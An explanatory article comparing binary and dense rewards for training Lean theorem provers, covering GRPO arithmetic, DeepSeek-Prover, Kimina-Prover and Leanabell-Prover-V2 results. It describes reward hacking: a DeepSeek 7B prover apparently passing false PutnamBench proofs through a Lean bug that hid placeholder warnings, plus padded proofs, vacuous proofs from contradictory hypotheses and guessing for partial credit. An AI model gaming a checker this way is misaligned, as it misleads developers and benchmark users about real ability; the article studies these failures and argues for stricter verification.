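# Dense and binary rewards in training theorem provers: what the published comparisons show

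## How provers are trained and what makes a reward binary or dense

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

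The standard reward for a prover is binary, 1 if the whole proof passes the check and 0 if it does not. This reward is hard to earn without a valid proof, but it carries little information, since a proof that fails only on its last line scores the same as gibberish. Some teams have therefore tried dense rewards, which also distinguish among failures, among successes, or among the steps of one attempt. A few have published comparisons with the binary reward. The extra detail brings a risk of reward exploitation (also called reward hacking), in which the model raises the measured reward without doing the intended task.

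### A three-line proof

DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Leanabell-Prover all write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People or models write the proofs, and a computer checks them. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's developers say they aim to combine the trust that comes from a small checking core with the convenience of automation.

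A theorem starts out in Lean as a goal, meaning a claim still to prove together with the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic is one command that transforms or closes the current goals. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, has a convenient small example. Take four natural numbers x, y, z and w, with the hypotheses h₁ (x = y), h₂ (y = z) and h₃ (z = w). The goal is x = w, and three tactics prove it:

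```
apply Eq.trans h₁    -- goal now: y = w
apply Eq.trans h₂    -- goal now: z = w
assumption           -- no goals left
```

`Eq.trans` states that equality is transitive. Applying it with h₁ reduces the goal `x = w` to `y = w`. The second line applies it again with h₂, and `assumption` closes the remaining goal by finding h₃ among the hypotheses. There is one open goal at the start and after each of the first two tactics, and none after the third, so the first two tactics make progress without changing the number of open goals.

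This proof can go wrong in two ways. Starting with h₂ instead of h₁ causes an error on the first line, because h₂ is not about x. Leaving out `assumption` causes no error in either remaining tactic, but the proof fails because z = w stays open. A binary reward gives both versions 0. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) distinguishes them by treating a tactic that raises no error as locally sound, even if the proof around it is never finished.

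Tactics are programs, sometimes elaborate ones, and can have bugs. They produce a complete proof in a much simpler language, and Lean's small core, the kernel, makes the final check of that proof. Keeping the kernel small and separate makes the whole system more trustworthy, according to *What is the kernel?*, part of an online guide to Lean's type checking.

A training pipeline that checks only for errors would give full reward to an empty proof, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal and triggers only a warning. Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, which a user can find by listing the axioms behind the theorem. The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk uses, it recommends a tool that rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves the original theorem. None of these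 checks can establish that the formal statement means what its writer intended.

### The training loop

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the basic loop in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, training on about 4,500 theorem statements. For each statement, the model writes a group of complete candidate proofs. Lean checks each one. A verified proof gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. The algorithm updates the model before the next round.

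Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Its central quantity is the advantage, a number that sets the direction and size of the update:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the attempt receives this number. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

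With a binary reward, the formula simplifies. If k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Each success then has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each failure has −√(k/(G − k)). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, gave failed proofs a negative reward instead of 0, but their reward is still binary, because any two distinct values give the same advantages after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

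Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 proofs per theorem. If only one succeeds, the mean reward is 1/32, or 0.031, and the standard deviation is 0.174. The successful proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, or about 5.57, and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18. Because the advantages always sum to zero, the success's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of all the failures combined.

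| Successes out of 32 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.174 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.174 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | no signal | none |

Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one problem equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the successful and failed attempts. Other things equal, a group with one success therefore moves the model about a third as far as an evenly split group, so the large figure for a lone success is a little misleading.

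If all 32 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as does *SCOPE-RL* (2026). The problem therefore contributes nothing to the update, even though the developer has generated and checked 32 proofs. The same happens when all 32 succeed, though the model then has less left to learn.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. At 1% per attempt, the chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.99^32, or 72.5%, so only 27.5% of groups contain a success. That share is nearly 97% at a 10% success rate and about 3% at 0.1%. Larger groups help, but slowly, since a theorem with a 1% success rate needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one proof. A theorem that the model never proves gives no signal at any group size.

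Bay and Yearick estimated how common this sparsity problem is on ordinary mathematics questions (not formal proofs), using the rates at which the model Llama-3.1-8B solved 215,608 problems over 64 attempts each. In groups of 8 attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and in groups of 32, 23% would give none. For 11.2% of the problems, no group size would help, because the model solved them in either none (4.0%) or all (7.2%) of its 64 attempts.

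One way to deal with sparse rewards is to select the training problems. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for general reasoning models, keeps sampling and discards every problem on which the attempts all succeed or all fail. Zhang and colleagues trained only on theorems that their model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, and Xin and colleagues also chose theorems with a moderate success rate. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out about DAPO's version, hard problems are the most likely to be dropped, which shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. This seems awkward for a prover, since its developers most want it to learn the theorems it cannot yet prove. Dense rewards instead extract some signal from the failed attempts.

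### Four kinds of dense reward

Not every dense reward does this, and those that do can let the prover take shortcuts. Whether a prover can exploit a reward depends mostly on whether an attempt that proves nothing can still receive credit.

**Success-gated bonuses** go only to verified proofs, so a model can exploit them only by writing correct proofs in a style that suits the bonus. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) bases such bonuses on how much automation a proof's tactics use and how far each tactic reduces the number of open goals. These bonuses cannot make rewards less sparse, since a group of 32 failures still scores 32 zeros. They do rank successful proofs against each other, and GRPO can give that ranking more weight than its designer may expect. If all 32 proofs are valid and half of them earn an extra 0.1, that half gets an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, the same as if the rest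 had failed.

**Penalties can vary within a failed proof.** Kim and Yun give a score of −0.05 to each tactic before the first error in a failed proof and −0.1 to each tactic from that error onward. Neither score is positive, but a milder penalty can still encourage the model to repeat a failure, depending on how the advantage is computed. Suppose a trainer gave each failed attempt a single score, −0.05 or −0.1, and applied the GRPO formula. In a group of failures split evenly between the two scores, those with −0.05 would get an advantage of +1, and training would push the model towards them. Kim and Yun avoid this by subtracting the group's average success rate from the tactic score without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantage of every tactic in a failed proof below zero.

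**Positive partial credit** rewards parts of an attempt even when the whole fails, so a model can exploit it by collecting reward without proving anything. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, a model looks for counterexamples to false conjectures. Under the dense reward, a wrong answer that parses scores between 0.10 and 0.35, while declining to answer brings a penalty of 0.20. A model that has no idea therefore scores at least 0.30 more by guessing, as long as its guess parses. Credit for valid proof steps could in principle be exploited too, because Lean can check that a tactic is sound but not that it is useful. A model could collect credit for true statements that don't help complete the proof.

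**Scores from a learned process reward model (PRM)** come from a separate model trained to grade the intermediate steps of a solution. Kim and Yun describe two common ways to train a PRM, using either labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, or measurements of how often random continuations from a step reach a right answer. An attempt that proves nothing can still receive reward if the PRM scores its steps highly. The PRM can also be wrong, so the model being trained may find and exploit the kinds of invalid step that the PRM overrates, which Lean-based credit does not allow. Kim and Yun did not test a PRM against their own method because the large sets of labelled steps that PRMs need do not yet exist for Lean. Much of the evidence about PRMs comes from models that reason in ordinary language.

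### Measuring the difference

The cleanest comparison trains the same starting model twice and changes only the reward. The outcomes to compare are pass rate, training stability and reward exploitation. The pass rate is the share of test problems the trained model proves. Training stability is whether reward and test scores keep rising, stall early or collapse, and how much the result depends on exact settings. Reward exploitation shows up when the dense reward rises but the number of verified proofs does not, or when the model learns a habit that earns reward in training but is useless elsewhere.

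Prover papers nearly always report the pass rate as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularised the measure for computer programs and gave an unbiased way to estimate it. The evaluator draws n attempts per problem, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

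pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct proofs among 64, for instance, pass@32 for that problem is about 75%.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle choose the best of k samples. Most uses of a language model have no such oracle, but provers can use Lean as one, so a pass@32 score describes results a user can actually get with 32 attempts.

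The measure responds unevenly to improvement. If training doubles the success rate on a theorem from 1% to 2% per attempt, pass@32 for that theorem rises from 27.5% to 47.6%. Doubling it from 10% to 20% raises pass@32 only from 96.6% to 99.9%. Pass@32 would therefore barely change if a reward made a prover much more reliable on theorems it could already usually prove within 32 attempts. The score also depends on sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that more random sampling works better for larger k, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a success.

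Two benchmarks recur in the comparisons. MiniF2F-test has 244 formalized competition and school problems, from sources including the American AMC and AIME contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. ProofNet-test has 186 formalized undergraduate problems and has generally been harder for these models. With tree search, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached 63.5% on miniF2F-test and 25.3% on ProofNet-test. Because both sets are small, one problem counts for 0.4 percentage points on miniF2F-test and 0.5 on ProofNet-test, so a one-point difference between two rewards is only two or three theorems.

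## DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover: training on verified success

DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover were among the strongest openly released provers of 2024 and 2025, and their main training signal was whether Lean accepted the complete proof. Their scores show how well a prover can perform when trained with a binary reward. It is harder to tell whether a denser reward would have improved them, because the published scores compare stages of training or whole systems, never two rewards on the same model.

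### What reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

Xin and colleagues at DeepSeek chose the binary reward because Lean's proof check is more reliable than a trained reward model, the usual source of feedback for language models.

They started from a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) that had already learned to write Lean proofs from examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A small penalty kept the model from drifting far from this starting point, which is a common guard against unstable training. They tested the model after each stage:

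| Stage | miniF2F-test, pass@128 | ProofNet-test, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with three example proofs in the prompt | 29.7% | 9.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |

Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points on miniF2F-test, or about three theorems, and 2.3 points on ProofNet-test, or about four. With 32 attempts per theorem instead of 128, the miniF2F-test score rose slightly more, from about 48.2% to 50.0%. Supervised fine-tuning had already added more than 20 points.

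Xin and colleagues found a gain at every number of attempts they tried, and the gain persisted as the number grew. They take this as a sign that the model had become able to prove more theorems. Earlier DeepSeek work on mathematics in ordinary language had instead found that reinforcement learning mostly made a model more consistent at producing answers it could already reach.

V1.5's tree search also uses a denser signal, a bonus for exploring new proof states. The bonus guides only the search for a proof, not training.

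These figures provide a scale for judging the reward experiments that other teams later ran on the same model. If a denser reward had doubled the benefit of the whole reinforcement learning stage, the model would have proved only about three more miniF2F-test theorems at pass@128.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: easier theorems instead of finer rewards

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, kept GRPO and the binary reward but trained on a much larger scale. Their main model has 671 billion parameters and could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt in training, compared with 2,048 for V1.5. In each iteration, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, which gave Lean 8,192 proofs to check. They justify the binary reward by saying it was the standard objective for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had rejected process reward models.

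Like the V1.5 team, they trained only on problems that the supervised model could sometimes solve, which reduces the number of groups that give no signal.

Before the reinforcement learning stage, the team had another way of getting more feedback, which was to break hard theorems into easier ones. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, plans a proof in ordinary language and then writes the plan as a Lean sketch. For the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², a sketch might look like this:

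```
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states a lemma, and each `sorry` marks a missing proof. A 7B prover then works on the lemmas one at a time. Once it has proved them all, their proofs are combined into a proof of the original theorem.

The lemmas also serve as training theorems, some with the earlier lemmas as hypotheses and some without. The team used them in expert iteration, a simpler kind of training in which the model attempts unsolved problems and the developers add its verified proofs to the data for the next round of fine-tuning.

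Some idealized arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose a proof needs four lemmas, and the model has an independent 20% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. Its chance of proving all four in one attempt is 0.16%, and 128 attempts at the whole theorem would produce a proof about 18.5% of the time. If it instead spends 32 of those attempts on each lemma, it will prove all four more than 99% of the time. The verdict is still binary, because a lemma counts only if it has a complete, verified proof, but each lemma gets its own verdict and is easier to prove than the whole theorem.

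This method also produced the hundreds of worked examples that prepared the large model for reinforcement learning. The team collected theorems that the 7B prover could not prove whole, though it could prove all their lemmas. They then paired the proof assembled from each theorem's lemmas with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

### The consistency reward

Once reinforcement learning began, the model's proofs often departed from the plan in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues responded with a consistency reward in the early steps of training, which penalizes a proof for leaving out planned lemmas. Suppose the reasoning sets out h₁ and h₂ from the sketch above. The model might follow the plan:

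```
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith
```

Or it might skip the lemmas and call a powerful tactic:

```
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Both proofs are valid, so both get a binary reward of 1. The consistency reward is lower for the second proof because h₁ and h₂ are missing. Many people would prefer this shorter proof, but training probably discourages it because single powerful tactics tend to fail on harder theorems, where the model needs to work through lemmas.

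Ren and colleagues do not give the size of the penalty in their main text, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and a group has 32 attempts, of which 8 are verified proofs that follow the plan and score 1, 8 are verified proofs that skip it and score 0.8, and 16 are failures that score 0. Under GRPO, the advantages are about 1.21, 0.77 and −0.99. Training would still reinforce both kinds of verified proof, but would reinforce those that follow the plan moderately more.

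The main text does not specify whether the penalty also applies to failed proofs. If it did, the effect on training would be much larger. Suppose all 32 attempts fail and half of them omit the planned lemmas. With a binary reward, this group contributes nothing to training. With the penalty, the attempts that include the lemmas get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, so the model learns to write out its planned lemmas even on a theorem it cannot prove. It could also avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas, or trivial ones. Using the reward only early in training limits how much the model can learn these behaviors.

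The consistency reward is closer to a format condition than to credit for mathematical progress, because it depends on whether the planned lemmas appear in the proof, regardless of whether they are useful.

Ren and colleagues report that the consistency reward made proofs more accurate, especially on complex, multi-step theorems, but they give no figures for this. The main text of their April 2025 paper has no ablation comparing runs with and without the reward. Its results tables also leave out the model's scores before reinforcement learning, so V2 offers less evidence than V1.5 about what the reward contributed.

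V2 scores much higher than V1.5. The large model proves 82.4% of miniF2F-test in 32 attempts. The 7B version is a more informative comparison because it grew out of the same base model as V1.5, and it proves 75.6% against V1.5's 50.0%. But its developers also fine-tuned it on the large model's outputs, let it reason at much greater length and tested it on a corrected version of the benchmark. With so many changes at once, the consistency reward may have contributed anywhere from nothing to several of those 25 points.

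### Kimina-Prover and later results

Project Numina, a group that works on AI for mathematics, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimina-Prover Preview, which appeared in the same month as DeepSeek-Prover-V2. According to Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek prepared its model for reinforcement learning by going from informal reasoning to a formal proof, while the Kimina team worked in the opposite direction. It started with finished formal proofs and their informal counterparts, and had general-purpose models reconstruct the reasoning that could have led to them.

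DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover seem to have used the same kind of reward. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a post on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) describes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as all taking their reward directly from the proof checker. GasStationManager is an outsider and qualifies the description with "from what I can tell".

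Ren and colleagues list both systems' scores on miniF2F-test:

| Attempts per theorem | Kimina-Prover Preview (72B) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.9% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 80.7% | 88.9% |

DeepSeek's model is about nine times as large, and the training data and preparation also differ, so we can't attribute this gap to the consistency reward.

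Other systems soon outperformed both. *Goedel-Prover-V2* has only 32 billion parameters but reaches 88.1% on miniF2F-test with 32 attempts, or 90.4% when it can correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. It also solves 86 problems in PutnamBench, a much harder set of problems from the Putnam Competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 with more than five times as many attempts per problem.

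By December 2025, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had the leading PutnamBench result, with 637 of 672 problems solved. Its proofs use about 17 lemmas on average, and each solved problem takes about five hours and costs about $54. This result depends heavily on how much work the system does at test time, so it is weak evidence about which training reward is best.

### False proofs that earned full reward

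PutnamBench also revealed a weakness in DeepSeek's reward. Ren and colleagues had reported that their large model solved 49 problems and that, surprisingly, their 7B model solved 13 others, often with an unusual technique involving cardinal numbers that never appeared in the large model's proofs. They described this as skill discovery by reinforcement learning.

Within a day, Lean users were examining the proofs in a forum thread that Jiang (2025) titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. One of them, Wang Jingting, noticed that the paper's two examples of the new technique seemed to prove nothing substantial. Others confirmed that both proofs were incomplete.

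The cause was a bug in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used. Lean has search tactics meant for people who are still working on a proof. If the search fails, the tactic can close the goal with the same placeholder that `sorry` uses, and Lean should then print a warning. This version failed to print the warning in certain proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that the bug was in Lean's front end and that these theorems never reached the kernel to be checked. The technique with cardinal numbers helped trigger the bug.

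Huajian Xin, the V1.5 paper's first author, said that DeepSeek's checking program for V1.5 relied on Lean's messages, and believed that V2 used the same program. If so, a false proof of this kind would have earned the full reward of 1.

The known errors in the published scores are small. Rute counts three false proofs, two on PutnamBench from the 7B model and one on miniF2F's validation set, which does not affect the miniF2F-test score. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the same three as a minimum. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the large model's 49 proofs through an independent checker, and all passed. But he found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, and after he corrected them, the total fell to 47.

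The 13 extra problems from the 7B model are more doubtful. According to participants in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledged in a July 2025 revision of its paper that the 7B model passed several PutnamBench problems through the fault. DeepSeek also wrote in the revision that the large model did not show this behavior. One participant doubted this because DeepSeek had removed the false miniF2F proof from its released files and lowered the large model's validation score by one problem to match.

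*ProofGate*, a later audit, examined 635 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the 72B Kimina-Prover and found no placeholders, which is reassuring about the published scores. The audit cannot rule out false proofs during training, because developers release only selected outputs from their models, and DeepSeek had already withdrawn the one known bad proof.

The 7B model still used the search tactic this way. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another of its PutnamBench attempts, in which a series of ordinary tactics fails and the proof falls back on the search tactic. The Kimina team's checking server scanned the attempt for `sorry` and passed it, although it had flagged one of DeepSeek's original examples. Listing the proof's axioms revealed the placeholder. The proof no longer compiled when the search tactic was removed.

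*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, suggests that the reward may have taught the small model to exploit the fault, as a possible reason why it beat the large one on these problems. The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible. If the model cannot validly prove a theorem but one attempt in 32 passes because of the fault, that attempt receives an advantage of 5.57, the highest possible in a group of that size. Expert iteration could have the same effect, because it adds whatever the checker accepts to the training data. The fault could also make an impossible theorem look like one of the moderately difficult ones that developers want to train on.

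However, the model could have used the fault to "solve" almost any theorem, and Jiang's thread includes some surprise that it did not do so more often. One suggestion was that training had stopped before the habit could become common. DeepSeek's training records might settle the question, but the company has not released them.

A prover can also receive a binary reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the hypotheses of a formalized problem contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a prover can finish without doing the intended mathematics. No proof checker can prevent this, because the proof is correct. DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

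Denser rewards would not have closed either loophole. The Lean fault could suppress other error messages as well as the warning, so a reward that gave credit for each tactic without an error would have had the same flaw. The remedy is a stricter check. Rute points out that listing the axioms behind each theorem would have caught the three false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorems did not exist. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends this check, an up-to-date version of Lean, and the strictest available verification for both the training reward and the final evaluation. Strict checking takes more computing time, but a developer who finds a loophole only after training may have to repeat the whole run.

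In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

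## Leanabell-Prover-V2: bonuses for the quality of verified proofs

Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained one prover with a binary reward, then trained it again with extra bonuses for good proofs, and none of the bonuses made much difference to its scores. The comparison is in an appendix to *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, from July 2025. DeepSeek's account of its consistency reward includes no such comparison.

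The team started with a 7B version of Kimina-Prover and fine-tuned it on about 7,000 examples to submit a proof to Lean partway through its reasoning, read any error messages and try again. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,800 theorems, with 24 attempts at each. They chose theorems that the fine-tuned model had proved in one to four of eight attempts.

### The reward formula

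The reward has two cases:

- failed proof: R_failed
- verified proof: R_success + λ₁ × tactic count + λ₂ × automation + λ₃ × goal reduction

R_failed and R_success are fixed numbers, with R_success around 1, and each λ is a weight that sets the strength of a bonus.

The tactic count is the number of tactics in the proof. The team included it because proofs with fewer tactics are often more streamlined.

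The automation bonus averages the "power" values of the proof's tactics, which lie between 0 and 1. The value is high for tactics that automate many steps, such as `ring` for algebraic identities, and low for basic steps such as `intro`, which brings a variable or hypothesis into the proof.

The goal-reduction bonus scores each tactic by how far it cuts the number of open goals:

score of a tactic = max(0, 1 − goals after ÷ goals before)

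A tactic scores 1 if it closes every remaining goal, 0.5 if it closes one of two, and 0 if the number of goals stays the same or increases.

The paper has a convenient example. The hypothesis h states that y is the function −3x + 5, and the theorem is that y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 for every x. Three tactics prove it, with goal counts of 1, 1, 1 and 0:

```
intro x    -- goals: 1 → 1, score 0
rw [h]     -- goals: 1 → 1, score 0
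ring       -- goals: 1 → 0, score 1
```

`intro x` fixes a value of x, `rw [h]` substitutes the formula for y, and `ring` does the algebra. The first two tactics score nothing, although `ring` could not finish the proof without them.

The appendix does not explain how to combine these scores into one bonus for the whole proof. Adding them gives 1 for this proof and for any other proof, of any length, that has a single open goal until its last step. A proof that splits its goal in two and then closes each half would have goal counts of 1, 2, 1 and 0 and a total score of 1.5, so adding would encourage splitting. Averaging gives 1/3 here and favors short proofs. The number of tactics is also slightly ambiguous. Lean's record of this proof has four entries because it lists the rewrite inside `rw [h]` separately, which would lower the average to 1/4.

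If the team averaged the scores, the automation and goal-reduction bonuses both favor proofs that use one powerful tactic. For the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², the single call to `nlinarith` would probably receive a larger bonus than the proof with two lemmas. DeepSeek's consistency reward instead favored proofs broken into lemmas.

### What the bonuses did to the pass rate

The team tested each bonus separately, with a weight of 1.0, and measured pass@32 on miniF2F-test:

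| Training | Pass@32 | Problems solved, of 244 | Compared with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1% | 154 | −13 |
| Binary reward | 68.4% | 167 | |
| With tactic-count bonus | 69.2% | 169 | +2 |
| With automation bonus | 68.0% | 166 | −1 |
| With goal-reduction bonus | 67.2% | 164 | −3 |

Leanabell-Prover-V2 reports one result per reward, so differences of one to three problems could easily be due to chance. It concludes that the simple reward was sufficient but that finer rewards are still worth exploring.

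The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret because the team says it prefers fewer tactics, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, so a longer proof gets a higher reward. Suppose a failed proof scores 0 and a group of 24 attempts contains 12 failures, 6 valid proofs with 3 tactics, which score 4 each, and 6 valid proofs with 20 tactics, which score 21 each. Under GRPO's formula, the advantages are −0.72 for the failures, −0.26 for the short proofs and 1.70 for the long ones, so training would discourage the short proofs even though they are correct.

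Reversing the sign alone would not fix this, because a valid proof with 20 tactics would score 1 − 20 = −19, far worse than a failure. The team probably rescaled the count in a way the formula omits, but we can't tell from the printed formula whether the 69.2% came from rewarding short proofs or long ones.

The bonuses also have different scales, so equal weights do not make them equally strong. The automation bonus can add at most 1 to the reward, while the printed tactic count has no upper limit. A fairer test would try several weights for each bonus.

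### Failed proofs still score the same

Every failed proof still gets R_failed, so this experiment does not test partial credit, and a group of 24 failures still gives no signal. The bonuses could in principle help when all 24 attempts succeed, but the team trained with *DAPO*, which discards those groups too. The bonuses could therefore only change how much training reinforces each valid proof in a group that also contains failures. Those mixed groups already gave a signal under the binary reward.

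The team says the shortage of useful problems is a limitation, particularly for strong models. When it applied the same selection rule to the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, only about 1,700 theorems remained. As one remedy, it suggests adding hints, such as part of a proof, to the prompt for theorems that the model never solves. This could produce some successes without changing the reward.

### Short proofs and exploitation

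The Kuaishou team did not measure reward exploitation. Doing so would have required comparing the proofs, such as their length and choice of tactics, before and after training with each bonus. Under the printed tactic-count formula, for example, the model could pad a proof with valid lines that do nothing, such as `have : True := trivial`.

A related task provides better evidence about rewards for short proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to shorten existing Lean proofs. The reward is the fraction by which the new proof is shorter than the old one, or 0 if the new proof is invalid or longer. Their printed formula also has the wrong sign. They subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying small differences in length.

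Reinforcement learning made the model much better at shortening a proof in one attempt, but not at finding the best of many:

| Average reduction in length | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F proofs, one attempt | 45.1% | 63.6% |
| miniF2F proofs, best of 32 | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| PutnamBench proofs, one attempt | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| PutnamBench proofs, best of 32 | 24.7% | 21.1% |

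Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, a common effect of reinforcement learning. That loss would be a disadvantage for a prover judged by pass@32.

The researchers also found a mild form of exploitation. Most of the shortened proofs ran faster in Lean, but some ran much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a shorter brute-force check of every case. These slow proofs disappeared when they selected candidates by Lean's measure of computing effort instead of length.

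Short proofs may still be useful for training. A model that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned on shortened proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F than one fine-tuned on the originals. This gives some reason to think that a well-designed bonus for brevity could help a prover slightly, although fine-tuning on short proofs is different from rewarding them.

### Letting the model read Lean's errors

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, letting the model read Lean's errors and revise its proof had a larger effect than any bonus. The Kimina model scored 68.4% (167 problems) when trained with this feedback in its reasoning, and 65.5% (160 problems) when trained without it, using the same algorithm and reward.

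The advantage seems to come from the revision itself. If we count only the first proof in each attempt, the model with feedback scores 64.7%, slightly below the model without it. One round of revision raises this to 68.4%. Three rounds raise it to 69.2%, which matches the score with the tactic-count bonus without changing the training reward.

The gain was smaller for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Its score stayed at 75.6% after training without feedback and rose to 76.6% after training with feedback. The team suggests that DeepSeek's earlier training had already brought out most of what the model could do.

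Mistral AI's later *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) also learned by revising proofs in response to Lean's feedback, and a proof counted as a success if it compiled. It solves every problem in miniF2F, so repeating the bonus experiment on a prover this strong would require a harder benchmark.

### Loss averaging and training collapse

The team's most serious training problem involved how to average over tokens when computing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. This setting is unrelated to proof quality. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but the developer still has to choose the averaging method.

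The original GRPO averages by attempt, taking the mean within each attempt and then the mean across attempts. Averaging by token takes a single mean over all the tokens in the group. Suppose one attempt has 2,000 tokens and another has 10,000. Averaging by attempt gives the two equal weight, so each token in the long attempt counts a fifth as much as a token in the short one. Averaging by token gives every token equal weight, so the long attempt counts five times as much as the short one.

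The Kuaishou team averaged by token in its main experiments. When it tried averaging by attempt on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, training collapsed. The team argues that the prover's attempts are long and vary widely in length, so averaging by attempt reduces how much the model learns from the longest ones. This explanation is plausible, but the team labels the collapsed run GRPO and the main run DAPO. These algorithms also differ in other ways, and the team does not specify in the appendix whether it held everything else fixed.

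Experiments on general reasoning models have had mixed results. *DAPO* reports that switching to averaging by token raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME contest only from 41% to 42%, but also made training more stable. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), averaging by token worked better on the base version of Qwen3-8B, while averaging by attempt usually worked better on the version that had already been trained further. The Kuaishou result doesn't fit this pattern, since DeepSeek's prover had already been trained extensively.

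Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Balanced Aggregation*, changing only the averaging rule. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Polaris set of mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Accuracy peaked at about 48% under both rules, then fell by the end of training to 43.5% with averaging by token and 46.1% with averaging by attempt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the same problems, finished slightly higher with averaging by token (32.9%) than with averaging by attempt (31.7%).

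Huang and colleagues explain this by the lengths of right and wrong answers. With a binary reward and averaging by attempt, the push towards successes and the push away from failures have equal total weight. Averaging by token gives failures more weight if they tend to be longer. For example, if failures average 9,000 tokens and successes 6,000, failures get 1.5 times as much weight. Huang and colleagues therefore expect averaging by token to work best when lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths. They propose averaging tokens separately within the successes and the failures, then weighting the two averages by the number of attempts in each. This usually gave final scores at least as good as those from the standard rules.

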